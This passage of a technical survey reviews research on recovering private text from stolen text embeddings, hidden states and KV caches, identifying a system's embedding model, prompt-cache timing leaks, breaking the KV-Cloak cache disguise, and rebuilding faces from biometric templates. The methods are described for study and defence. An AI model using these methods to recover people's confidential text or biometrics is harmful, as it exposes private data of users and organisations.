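Passwords are shorter still, but many have little meaning for an embedding model to capture. Seputis and colleagues tested 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three levels of difficulty. The attack on text-embedding-ada-002 recovered 36 per cent of the easy ones (such as "sandy13"), 22 per cent of the medium ones ("tribon1399") and 4 per cent of the hard ones, although it had not been trained specifically to recover passwords. The attack on GTR-base recovered none.

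In this test, each password was the whole text. A password in the middle of a long email would share its vector with the rest of the chunk, so it is unlikely to be recovered at the same rate. An attacker may not need a trained inverter for weak passwords stored on their own, since they could embed a list of common passwords and look for a match. All these figures apply only if the organisation stores its vectors unaltered; Seputis and colleagues found that slight noise or 8-bit rounding weakened the attack.

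### Measuring the harm

A reconstruction can get almost every word right and miss the secret, or get the wording wrong and reveal it. Suppose a stolen vector comes from the sentence "The board will cut 40 jobs in Leeds in March", and compare two possible reconstructions:

| Reconstruction | Exact match | BLEU | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board will cut 90 jobs in Luton in March | No | 35 | Job cuts are due in March, but the number and place are wrong |
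| Forty redundancies planned for Leeds this spring | No | 0 | The number, the place and the approximate date |

The second reconstruction is more damaging, but it gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the original. Exact match, which scores the two the same, is useful when the precise characters matter, as with a password or an account number, but it understates the harm for most business documents.

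Morris and colleagues found such a gap in a public set of hospital notes, which had invented names in place of the patients' real ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens. vec2text recovered only 26 per cent of the notes exactly, but 89 per cent of the full names. A language model has almost no chance of guessing an invented full name, so nearly all the recovered names must have come from the vector. Specialised medical terms were harder to recover than common words such as "arrived". One failed reconstruction changed the surname Arntson to "Arpson", but the text still showed that the patient was an infant on a breathing tube. Someone who knew the family could probably identify the infant.

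Word overlap can also overstate an attack's success by counting words that reveal nothing. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) compares an attack that predicts an unordered set of words with one that writes a whole sentence in a single attempt. On sentences derived from Wikipedia, the word-set attack overlapped slightly more with the originals, at 35 to 39 per cent against 32 to 36. But it recovered only 2 to 3 per cent of the named entities, such as people and places, while the sentence-writing attack recovered 12 to 17 per cent. On short chat sentences, the sentence-writing attack recovered 26 to 51 per cent of named entities.

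Some researchers ask a language model to judge the leak instead. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) gave GPT-4o each original email with its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. Unlike BLEU, a language model can recognise a paraphrase. But the question allows only yes or no, so a reconstruction that reveals that an email is about a meeting counts as much as one that reveals everyone's salary. The percentage of emails judged to leak is therefore a poor measure of how serious the leaks are.

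*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses a stricter test. It lists the sensitive words in each text beforehand and counts a leak if any of them appears in the reconstruction. An organisation could do the same with its own client names, diagnoses or prices. The test misses paraphrases, so a list containing "40" would miss the "Forty" in the example above. The paper also records how much probability the attack assigns to the true sensitive words, which can reveal a partial leak even when the attack's final answer is wrong.

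With any of these measures, the attacker's score has to be compared with what they could have guessed without the vector. Tragoudaras and colleagues tested whether embedding models reveal facts from their training data. They made a vector from a sentence with its names blanked out, then checked whether an attack model rated the true sentence as more likely than a copy with different names. Averaged over whole sentences, the attack model favoured the true version by 5 to 9 per cent with the vector and by 7 to 13 per cent without it, so the first figure alone is not evidence of a leak. When they scored only the changed words, the difference was 25 to 34 per cent with the vector and at most 2 per cent without it.

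## Experiments with little data or an unknown embedding model

To train vec2text, an attacker has to embed millions of texts with the victim's model, which is impossible if the model runs only on the victim's machines. Later attacks need much less. Some use a thousand leaked pairs of texts and vectors, others use one stolen vector and a few thousand queries, and the most ambitious use only stolen vectors.

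### A thousand leaked pairs

In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) split the attack into two steps. The attacker first trains a decoder to turn the vectors of an open model (FLAN-T5 in the experiments) back into text. Training takes 150,000 public texts and about three hours on one GPU, and the same decoder works for every victim. The attacker then converts the victim's vectors into the kind the decoder was trained on.

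ALGEN does this conversion with a single matrix. The attacker embeds the leaked texts with their own model, then stacks the victim's vectors as the rows of E_V and their own as the rows of E_A. They look for the matrix W that brings E_V W as close as possible to E_A. The least-squares solution is

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

To read a stolen vector, the attacker multiplies it by W and gives the result to the decoder. This works only if one model's arrangement of texts is roughly a rotated and stretched copy of the other's.

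Chen and colleagues scored the results with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on vectors from two OpenAI models, while vec2text scored below 20 on open models. ALGEN's decoder reached only 54 on its own model's vectors, which need no conversion, so more of the lost accuracy comes from the decoder than from the matrix.

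Chen and colleagues also call the attack partially successful with a single leaked pair, which gave a score of about 10. That is weak evidence, since random vectors scored 7. The algebra shows why one pair is worth so little. When there are fewer pairs than numbers in a vector, the inverse in the formula does not exist, and the usual substitute gives the smallest matrix that fits the data. If the leaked text has the unit-length vector v in the victim's model and a in the attacker's, this matrix turns every stolen vector u into

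(u · v) a

The decoder therefore always receives a multiple of the same vector, a, so the only information it gets about the stolen text is how similar that text is to the leaked one. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20.

The score of 41 also depends on the texts. The decoder's training texts and the stolen texts came from the same web collection. On passages from a search-engine dataset, the score for text-embedding-ada-002 was 24 with a decoder trained on similar passages and 19 with one trained on the web collection. Names and dates were harder to recover than ordinary words. Chen and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of true items that an attack finds with the share of its guesses that are right. For OpenAI vectors, F1 was 34 out of 100 for organisations and 14 for dates.

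A thief might get a thousand pairs of text and vector from a database that keeps the text of only some records. A customer or employee whose own documents are in the system would also have pairs once the vectors leaked, if they could tell which vectors were theirs.

### One stolen vector and access to the model

An attacker who can query the victim's model does not need leaked pairs, but vec2text still requires new training for each embedding model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) remove that step with ZSinvert, the method they present in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. They do not aim for exact recovery, because they see the main danger as a thief learning some confidential content, which is "a much lower bar and a more realistic threat than exact recovery".

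ZSinvert uses an ordinary language model to propose words and the stolen vector to choose among them:

1. The attacker prompts the language model with "tell me a story" and keeps 30 partial texts at a time. The model proposes 30 likely next tokens for each. The attacker embeds all 900 extended texts with the victim's model, keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector, and continues until the text is long enough.
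2. The attacker repeats the search with the prompt "write a sentence similar to:", followed by the best text so far.
3. A correction model takes the candidates from all rounds and predicts the original text. The attacker uses its prediction to start the next round.

The correction model never receives the stolen vector, so it needs no retraining for a new embedding model. Zhang and colleagues trained it in ten minutes on failed reconstructions from one embedding model, Contriever, and it also helped with three others. For GTR, it raised F1, a measure of shared words regardless of order, from 32 to 54. Across the four models, F1 was between 50 and 60 on 32-token passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of web passages. One passage said that removing a 45-foot tree costs about $450, and its reconstruction was a different sentence with both figures correct.

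Zhang and colleagues then tried the method without the correction model on the first 32 tokens of emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. GPT-4 judged that between 82 and 92 per cent of the reconstructions leaked something about the original, depending on the embedding model. The model with the 92 per cent rate had the lowest word overlap, an F1 of 22. One garbled reconstruction still showed that someone was being congratulated on a promotion to MD. But GPT-4 answered only a lenient yes-or-no question about whether "any information" leaked, and the researchers did not compare the reconstructions with text written without the vector.

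F1 stayed near 50 as passages grew from 16 to 128 tokens, whereas vec2text's results declined steeply. However, the two results use measures that are not equivalent. Long English texts share more common words by chance than short ones, so F1 could stay steady even if more content was lost.

ZSinvert took 30 to 90 seconds per text on one GPU. Reconstructing the texts behind a million stolen vectors would take that GPU one to three years, compared with about 48 days for a trained vec2text at the speed Elaasar and Lopes measured. Because the thief can query the model, it would be faster to embed a word such as "redundancies", search the stolen vectors for the closest matches and reconstruct only those.

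### Fewer queries with a map learned on the way

At these settings, each ZSinvert search for a 32-token text embeds about 28,000 partial texts. An attacker can easily do this with an open model on their own machine, but a commercial vendor might notice so many requests. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes most of the comparisons with a local embedding model instead. The attacker sends a small share of the candidates to the victim's model and uses the returned vectors to learn how to convert local vectors into the victim model's vectors.

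For each new word, a small language model proposes up to 1,000 varied continuations. The local model embeds them, a matrix W converts the results into the victim's space, and the attacker sends the most promising texts to the victim's model. They then refit the matrix to everything collected so far:

W_t = (E_tᵀ E_t + λI)⁻¹ E_tᵀ Ẽ_t

The rows of E_t are the local vectors of all the texts sent up to step t, the rows of Ẽ_t are the victim's vectors for the same texts, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ALGEN's with an extra term, λI, and it maps from the attacker's space to the victim's instead of the reverse. The number λ, set to 0.1 in the experiments, penalises large entries in W. This technique, ridge regression, gives a usable answer even when there are far fewer texts than dimensions.

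The attacker ranks the candidates by

S = z(y) + c_t × z(cos(ê, e))

Here y is the language model's score for the new word, ê is the candidate's converted vector, e is the stolen vector, and z puts the two scores on a common scale. The weight c_t is the average similarity between the vectors that the matrix predicted for the latest texts and the ones the victim's model returned. The choice depends mostly on what reads as normal English while the matrix is poor, and closeness to the stolen vector counts for more as the matrix improves. The search keeps the ten best texts and extends them with the next word.

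The matrix only has to be accurate for texts like the one under attack, which is easier than converting every possible text. On medical abstracts, the converted vectors had an average similarity of 0.61 to the true text-embedding-3-small vectors, compared with 0.32 for ALGEN's fixed matrix.

On 200 MS MARCO texts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text reached a BLEU-2 score of 17.1. BLEU-2 is a version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word sequences. A stronger local embedding model raised the score to 20.9. Zero2Text scored about the same on medical abstracts (18.0), so it does not seem to need prior knowledge of the subject. Against another embedding model, Zero2Text recovered the name BACnet, a protocol for controlling equipment in buildings. It also added a claim, absent from the original, that this was the most widely used protocol in the industry, and an attacker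 could not easily tell which part was accurate.

A BLEU-2 of 17.1 is far from full recovery. In the same test, vec2text scored 2.8 and ALGEN 1.9, but Kim and colleagues limited both to 1,000 training pairs from a different kind of text. Elaasar and Lopes found that vec2text, with full training, exactly recovered 24.5 to 47.4 per cent of short instructions from the same OpenAI model's vectors. In its own paper, ALGEN scored a BLEU-2 of about 29 on OpenAI vectors when its 1,000 training pairs resembled the stolen texts.

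The limit on pairs also favours Zero2Text when methods are compared by the number of queries they need. Zero2Text sent the victim's model an average of 2,180 texts for each reconstruction. At that rate, inverting 2,300 vectors would take about five million queries, as many as building vec2text's training set. Zero2Text is therefore better suited to recovering a few texts than a whole archive.

### Nothing but stolen vectors

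A thief may have stolen vectors but have no texts paired with them, no access to the embedding model and no knowledge of which model it is. The distances between the vectors are then known, but not the texts they represent. The thief could still make sense of the vectors if every good model arranged texts in much the same way.

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their designs, training data or media differ. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, proposes a stronger version for models with the same training objective and medium. This version adds that one can learn to translate between two such models' embeddings without having any text embedded by both.

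The original hypothesis is in dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can inflate the usual similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for a shared overall geometry disappeared, though models still matched on which items were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can produce this result when researchers apply it to the highest score across many layers, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the scores for neighbours and for overall geometry differ in what they compare, as well as in scale. A thief needs only a translation that works between the victim's model and one the thief can use, which is a much weaker requirement than the general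 hypothesis.

The translation method is called vec2vec. Small networks called adapters convert each model's vectors into a shared space, a common network processes them there, and further adapters convert them into either model's format. The attacker trains all of this on the stolen vectors and on vectors of unrelated texts from a model they control. With no correct answers to learn from, training relies on indirect tests:

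- **Adversarial loss.** Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. Training adjusts the translator until the discriminator can no longer do so. This makes the translated collection look right as a whole, but a payroll memo could still end up where a recipe belongs.
- **Cycle-consistency loss.** A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started. A similar loss applies to vectors that pass through the shared space and return directly to their own.
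- **Geometry loss.** Translation should preserve the similarity between each pair of vectors. If a question and a memo have a similarity of 0.96 in one space, they should have about 0.96 in the other.

When Jha and colleagues removed either the geometry loss or the cycle-consistency loss in a test on one pair of models, the share of vectors that the translator matched correctly fell from 91 per cent to zero.

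"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" tested vec2vec on five open embedding models: GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite. Each translator between two models was trained on a million vectors from each, all made from questions and Wikipedia answers. A translation counted as correct if it was closer to the true vector for its text than to any other vector in the test batch, which held 800 vectors for tweets and 8,192 for the other datasets. GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on BERT, so the table separates pairs of these models from the other pairs.

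| Test texts | Related models, translated | Related models, untranslated | Unrelated models, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 99–100% | 99–100% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 91–100% | 89–100% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 46–100% | 59–100% | 1–60% |

Translation raised the match rate between unrelated models from almost nothing to between 82 and 100 per cent on familiar text. It was much less reliable on medical records. Only GTE and Stella scored perfectly there, and their vectors already matched perfectly without translation. For most of the other related pairs, translation made the match worse.

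A correct match does not in itself reveal any text. To find out what an attacker could learn, Jha and colleagues compared the translated vector of each medical record with 2,673 descriptions of diseases. For unrelated models, the ten closest descriptions included at least one correct one for 9 to 36 per cent of the records. An attacker who knew the model would have reached 76 to 100 per cent. The researchers also applied ZSinvert to translated vectors of 50 Enron emails, and for the best model pairs GPT-4o judged that up to 80 per cent of the reconstructions leaked something. With 50 emails, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points either way, and GPT-4o was again answering the lenient yes-or-no question.

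The attack's success depends heavily on the number of stolen vectors. In a test that translated from GTE to GTR, the attacker had a million vectors of their own. The attack gave 81 per cent correct matches with 50,000 stolen vectors, but 1 per cent with 10,000. A small company's document store might therefore hold too few vectors for this attack to work.

Training was also slow and unstable. A translator usually took one to seven days to train on a GPU. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. A real attacker would have to recognise the good runs without knowing the right answers, perhaps by checking whether the reconstructed texts made sense.

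### A faster and steadier translation

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with a simpler procedure that finishes in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The procedure assumes that a linear map, close to a pure rotation, is enough to convert embeddings from one space to the other.

The procedure sorts each collection into 20 clusters and measures how similar the cluster centres are to one another. It then searches for the pairing of clusters across the two collections that makes these similarities agree best. Suppose that in the stolen collection, clusters A and B have a similarity of 0.8, while C has 0.3 with A and 0.2 with B. If pay and pensions have a similarity of about 0.8 in the attacker's collection, while parking has about 0.3 with pay and 0.2 with pensions, then A is probably pay, B pensions and C parking. The procedure repeats this 30 times to average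 out bad pairings, then describes each vector by its similarities to the cluster centres and uses this description to find rough counterparts in the other collection. It fits a rotation to those counterparts, then repeatedly searches for better ones and refits the rotation.

Dar tested the same 20 combinations of models and got 96 to 100 per cent correct matches on all of them, with almost no variation between runs. For E5 to GTR, the hardest case for vec2vec, accuracy rose from 82 to 96 per cent. Each side had only about 26,000 vectors, so a collection with fewer than 50,000 can be at risk.

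These tests used only questions and Wikipedia answers, and Dar did not try to recover text from the translated vectors. In both studies, the two sets of training vectors came from the same dataset. A thief who does not know what is in a stolen database may have trouble finding similar text. If the stolen clusters are about drilling permits and the thief's are about football and film, there may be no good way to pair them.

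### Finding out which model a system uses

An attacker who can identify the embedding model may not need to translate embeddings. The embedding inference attack that Raelijohn and colleagues published in July 2026 identifies the model from the documents a search system returns. The attacker sees neither the vectors nor the documents' ranking, and the attack does not recover any text.

To compare the target's results with those of each candidate model, the attacker uses the Jaccard index, the number of documents that two sets share divided by the number in either:

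J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the target returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 4, their Jaccard similarity J is 2/4, and the attacker rules that candidate out. The attacker continues until one candidate remains.

One experiment used 13 open embedding models and about 7,400 MS MARCO passages. With three documents per answer, 1,249 of 7,433 machine-written questions could each distinguish the true model from the other 12. With five documents per answer, 4,547 could. Strings of random letters also worked, because models differ in which documents they place closest to nonsense. Withholding documents with a similarity below 0.6 cut the number of useful questions to 194, but for some models it also hid many relevant documents from honest users.

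In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) no longer assume that the attacker has the target's documents or that the true model is among the candidates. Their attacker builds a small substitute collection from the passages the target returns. If the system shows only a written answer, the attacker adds a string to the question and checks whether the answer reveals a chosen topic. The string is designed to retrieve passages on that topic under one embedding model but rarely under others.

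Garra and colleagues tested the attack on 53 embedding models, 19 of which the attacker had access to. The correct result was to name the model if it was one of those 19, and to report it as unknown if it was one of the other 34. The attack was correct for every model when it used full rankings, for 94.3 per cent when it used three unordered passages, and for 92.5 per cent when it used only written answers. Garra and colleagues conclude that a system "gains little security from keeping its embedding model obscure", but attackers cannot use this method to name a model they have never had access to.

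### How much a hidden model protects a stolen database

If the organisation uses an off-the-shelf model, hiding its name offers very little protection. A thief with the database can identify the model more easily than someone at a chat window, because the length of the vectors narrows the choice. At most six of the 13 models in Raelijohn and colleagues' test share a vector length. If one stolen record includes its text, the thief can embed that text with each remaining candidate and see which one reproduces the stolen vector. A published press release that is probably in the database would also work if the thief can guess how the system split it into chunks.

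An embedding model that outsiders cannot query is a real obstacle to attackers. The medical-record test gives a rough idea of how much it helps. The attack found a correct diagnosis for at least 76 per cent of records with the right model, but for at most 36 per cent when it had to translate between unrelated models. Translation also needs tens of thousands of vectors and, as far as anyone has shown, text similar in kind to the text that was embedded. A thief who manages it is more likely to learn topics and a few names than exact sentences.

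This protection depends on the private model being different enough from public ones. Many organisations would make theirs by fine-tuning a public model on their own documents. GTE, E5 and Stella were trained much more separately than that, yet their vectors for ordinary text matched almost perfectly without translation. An attacker may therefore be able to use the original public model against a lightly fine-tuned one, though none of these studies tested such a model.

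Keeping the embedding model secret protects less if pairs of texts and their embeddings leak, since ALGEN needs only about a thousand pairs and no access to the model. Secrecy doesn't help at all if the thief finds the text stored beside the vectors.

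## Experiments on model caches, face templates and voice templates

A vector database stores one vector per chunk of text, while the language model that answers a question computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. An attacker who obtains these hidden states should be able to recover the text much more easily than from a stored embedding.

### Where a model's internal numbers leave the machine

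Hidden states normally exist only briefly, in a graphics card's memory. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements that expose them to someone else. In collaborative inference, a phone or a hospital server runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to another company, which runs the rest. Part of the appeal is privacy, since the text itself stays on the phone or server. In the other arrangement, an outside auditor reads hidden states from the deeper layers to look for signs of false or harmful output.

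A language model computes a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer, and keeps them in a KV cache to use whenever it writes another token. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache's size at roughly 1 MB per token, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes about 4 GB. Graphics cards have little memory to spare, so operators move caches to ordinary memory or disk and let customers share identical parts. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) observes that operators encrypt the user's connection but almost always leave the cache unencrypted. Some services run the model inside protected hardware that even the cloud company cannot look into, but keep the cache outside it to save space.

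### Recovering prompts from hidden states

The injectivity theorem implies that the hidden states determine the prompt, and the SIPIT algorithm, from the same paper, recovers it token by token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a gradual search instead. The search starts with an arbitrary input vector, runs the model, measures the gap between the resulting hidden state and the stolen one, and adjusts the vector to shrink the gap. It looks for a real token near the result only after these adjustments.

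On ten-token prompts to GPT-2 small, this method recovered 66.9 per cent of 450 prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 prompts. SIPIT did better in a direct comparison, recovering all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 30 seconds for the other method.

Most of the slower method's mistakes were common function words, while it recovered content words almost perfectly, the reverse of the pattern with document embeddings. The attacker can detect a mistake without knowing the prompt by running the recovered tokens through the model, because a single wrong token makes the accumulated error about ten orders of magnitude larger.

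GPT-2 small is a tiny model from 2019, but Dong and colleagues attacked models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the attacker receives the hidden states as part of its normal work and knows which layer they come from. An attacker who also has the model's weights can search for the input vectors much as Słowikowski and Majewski did. That search becomes unstable for deep layers, so Dong and colleagues built each input vector from about 4,000 fixed base vectors and adjusted only the proportions. The table shows their best exact-match result at each layer of Llama-2-7B, for 479 instructions of at most 63 tokens.

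| Layer, out of 32 | Exact match | F1 for shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

A prompt's length gives it little protection here, because every token has its own hidden state. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical query of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.9. Vec2text, by contrast, failed on most texts of 100 tokens. None of the long Llama-3 reconstructions was perfect, but the errors, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", often had little effect on the meaning.

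An attacker who can see a model's hidden states but not its weights, as an auditor might, can send their own prompts through the model and train a second model to translate hidden states into text. The second model exactly recovered 61 per cent of short instructions when its training prompts came from the same collection as those instructions. A version trained on general requests worked well on mental-health questions but produced nothing meaningful for long programming questions.

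Dong and colleagues found no easy defence. Running the model at 4-bit precision barely affected the translation attack. When they added a moderate amount of noise to the model's input, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell below 40 per cent, but the attack still worked almost as well. Enough noise to stop the attack reduced the model to guessing. They recommend processors that keep data encrypted in memory. They did not attack any live system. An outside intruder would first have to break into the partner or auditor that receives the hidden states, so for most organisations the risk depends mainly on whom they trust to run part of their model.

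### Reading a KV cache

Luo and colleagues assume the attacker has both the cache and the model's weights, as a cloud company might. Their main attack works like SIPIT but compares cache entries instead of hidden states. The distances for wrong tokens cluster together, while the distance for the right token is much smaller. Trying the most likely tokens first saves time, and the cache from any single layer is enough.

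The attack was tested on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Its strongest version first uses the caches of known texts to estimate how close a true match should be. This version scored between 98 and 100 on Rouge-L, a 100-point measure of word overlap, at the first, middle and last layers of five open models.

The results varied more by layer when the victim ran a fine-tuned model and the attacker had only the public original. Rouge-L was 87 at the first layer, 12 at the middle one and 48 at the last. When the attacker used the weights of LLaMA-7B against LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained separately, Rouge-L never exceeded 5. Fine-tuning a public model therefore gives an organisation little protection if the thief has the whole cache, which includes the first layer.

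Less precise methods also work. An attacker can load a complete stolen cache into the model and ask it to repeat the conversation so far, which gave an average Rouge-L of 42. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) fits one linear map from cached vectors to token vectors and picks the nearest token, without running candidates. This identified every test token from the first layer of the Kimi-VL model, and typically 50 to 80 per cent of tokens from a layer of the models tested. The paper concludes that operators should protect a cache like the prompt itself.

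### A cheap disguise and how it failed

The obvious protection is encryption. Luo and colleagues measured standard AES encryption at about 3,000 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, nearly as long as the model had taken to compute the cache in the first place. They proposed a disguise called KV-Cloak, which took 15 milliseconds. In the released software, it turns a block of value vectors V, with one row per token, into

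C = S P (V M + A)

M mixes the columns, A adds a marker to one row so that the server can undo the disguise, P shuffles the rows and S mixes them. S, M and A are secret and stay the same for every block, while P is new for each one. A block of 16 tokens has 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, and Luo and colleagues argued that no attacker could try them all. Their own attacks on the scheme did no better than chance.

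Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke the disguise with a prompt that repeats a single token. At the first layer, the value vectors of all 16 tokens are then identical, so shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker moves, and it has just 16 possible positions. Subtracting one disguised block from another cancels the text:

C_i − C_j = (s_i − s_j) aᵀ

Here a is the marker and s_i and s_j are columns of S, so the differences expose two of the secrets. The attacker can then work out the third, M, because they know the vector of the repeated token. Seeing all 16 positions takes an average of 16 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54 blocks, or about 870 tokens. In tests on 100 sets of secrets, a 512-token prompt was never long enough and a 2,048-token prompt always was.

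Once they had the secrets, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, across eleven models, but not the order of the tokens within each block. A language model used to reorder them put only 29 per cent of tokens in the right position and reconstructed just one of 602 prompts exactly.

Order matters less when the attacker is looking for one fact. Yi and colleagues wrote 100 requests that each contained a password, card number, name or similar item, and gave the attack the surrounding words and 100 candidates. It picked the right candidate 97.5 per cent of the time. An attacker could use this to find out which of a hundred known patients a request was about, but not to recover a strong password they had never seen.

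The attacker must be able to read disguised caches and send their own prompts under the same secrets as the victim. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real deployments meet that condition. When they replaced the secrets, recovery fell to 0.4 per cent until they repeated the calibration. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw.

As a replacement, Yi and colleagues built VeilKV, which uses real encryption and detects tampering. It took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a prompt's cache, depending on the prompt's length, compared with about 33 milliseconds for the unoptimised form of KV-Cloak. Prompts in the slowest group had 512 to 767 tokens, which means a cache of 0.13 to 0.2 GB at the precision used. VeilKV therefore took roughly 3 to 4 seconds per gigabyte for these prompts, no faster than the encryption Luo and colleagues had rejected. Both measurements come from research prototypes,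 so faster code may narrow the gap.

### Guessing a prompt through a shared cache

An attacker with an ordinary account may be able to tell whether their prompt has reused part of another customer's cache, though they cannot read the cache itself. If a customer sends "Draft a redundancy letter for the Leeds office" and the attacker then sends a prompt with the same opening, the server can skip the work for the shared words, and the attacker's answer starts sooner. The attacker learns only whether they guessed the opening correctly.

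In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services for this leak in September and October 2024. They sent long prompts of random letters from a "victim" account, then timed the responses to prompts from an "attacker" account. Some of the attacker's prompts shared the first 95 per cent of a victim's prompt and others were new. Eight providers reused caches, and seven of them shared caches across all their customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, both for text-embedding-3-small, the embedding model used in several of the inversion experiments. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

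The audit is good evidence that commercial services had the leak, but it did not reconstruct any stranger's prompt. Its 5,000-token prompts also made the time saved by caching unusually easy to detect.

Wu and colleagues reconstructed prompts on their own server with simulated users, using the order of the answers instead of their timing. SGLang, a program for running language models, moved requests to the front of the queue if they matched more of the stored cache. The attacker's own language model proposed likely next tokens, and the attacker sent one request per guess among many dummy requests. The right guess came back before the wrong ones, and the attacker went on to the next token. The reported success rate was 95 per cent when the attacker had no background knowledge. If the attacker knew the template that users were filling in, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender,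 age, weight and height. ByteDance, one of the companies that Wu and colleagues notified, acknowledged the leak.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) used timing to recover 91.5 per cent of tokens in a simulation, with about 119 queries per recovered token.

Luo and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical. Many servers share caches only in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to guess 16 tokens at once. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ combinations. The argument is convincing for an unknown message but much weaker for a filled-in form. If 15 of the tokens come from a known template and the other is one of 50 diagnoses, the attacker needs at most 50 guesses.

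Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers. As *Mirage* (2026) notes, it also gives up the benefit of reusing shared openings, which can be large because many requests begin with the same long instructions. According to *CachePrune* (2026), separate caches drastically reduce cache hits and increase memory use. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* suggests sharing only in units of several tokens, which makes guessing harder but still possible. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) ties the lookup of cached text to the authenticated user, so another user's identical prompt does not retrieve it. According to the paper, operators can do this without giving up all reuse between users.

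### How face and voice logins use a template

Face and voice logins also depend on embeddings. *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024) divides the process into two phases. When a user enrols, the system computes one or more embeddings from a photo or recording and stores them as the user's template, t. When someone later tries to log in, the system computes a new embedding, x, and typically accepts it if

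cos(t, x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Voice systems often store several recordings per person. As *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) explains, they may then use the highest of the similarities or compare the new recording with the average of the stored ones.

A password system can avoid this kind of comparison. It stores a hash, a scrambled value that changes completely if one letter of the password changes, and checks for an exact match. Two photos of the same person never give the same vector, so ordinary hashing would lock everyone out. A face recognition system has to keep templates in a form that preserves similarity, which an attacker can also exploit.

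The threshold sets the false match rate, the share of strangers the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 unrelated faces against one account has about a 63 per cent chance of getting in, if the attempts are independent. At 1 in a million, the chance is 0.1 per cent. A success rate for a rebuilt face therefore means little without the false match rate at which the researchers measured it.

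### Rebuilding a face or a voice

*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) tests a rebuilt face in two ways. The type-I test compares it with the photo that produced the template, and the harder type-II test compares it with another photo of the same person. For example, a rebuilt face might have a similarity of 0.8 to the stolen template, and another photo of the victim might have 0.7. If the two differ from the template in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With a threshold of 0.6, the rebuilt face would open the account whose template leaked, but not an account where the victim had enrolled with the other photo. Type-II results therefore indicate how far a breach at one organisation endangers logins at another.

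*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) uses an adapter to connect the embeddings to an existing large, general-purpose face model, so the attacker does not have to train a whole face generator. Shahreza and Marcel have also studied reconstruction with a different face recognition model from the victim's, and reconstruction in three dimensions. A three-dimensional face is more useful to an impostor than a flat picture, because a camera can view it from several angles.

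*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) covers the case where an attacker has no template, only the login system's responses. Zero-order optimisation improves a guess by trying variations and comparing the outputs, without access to the model's internals. Eigenfaces are the main ways face images differ, so searching among them involves far fewer numbers than searching pixel by pixel.

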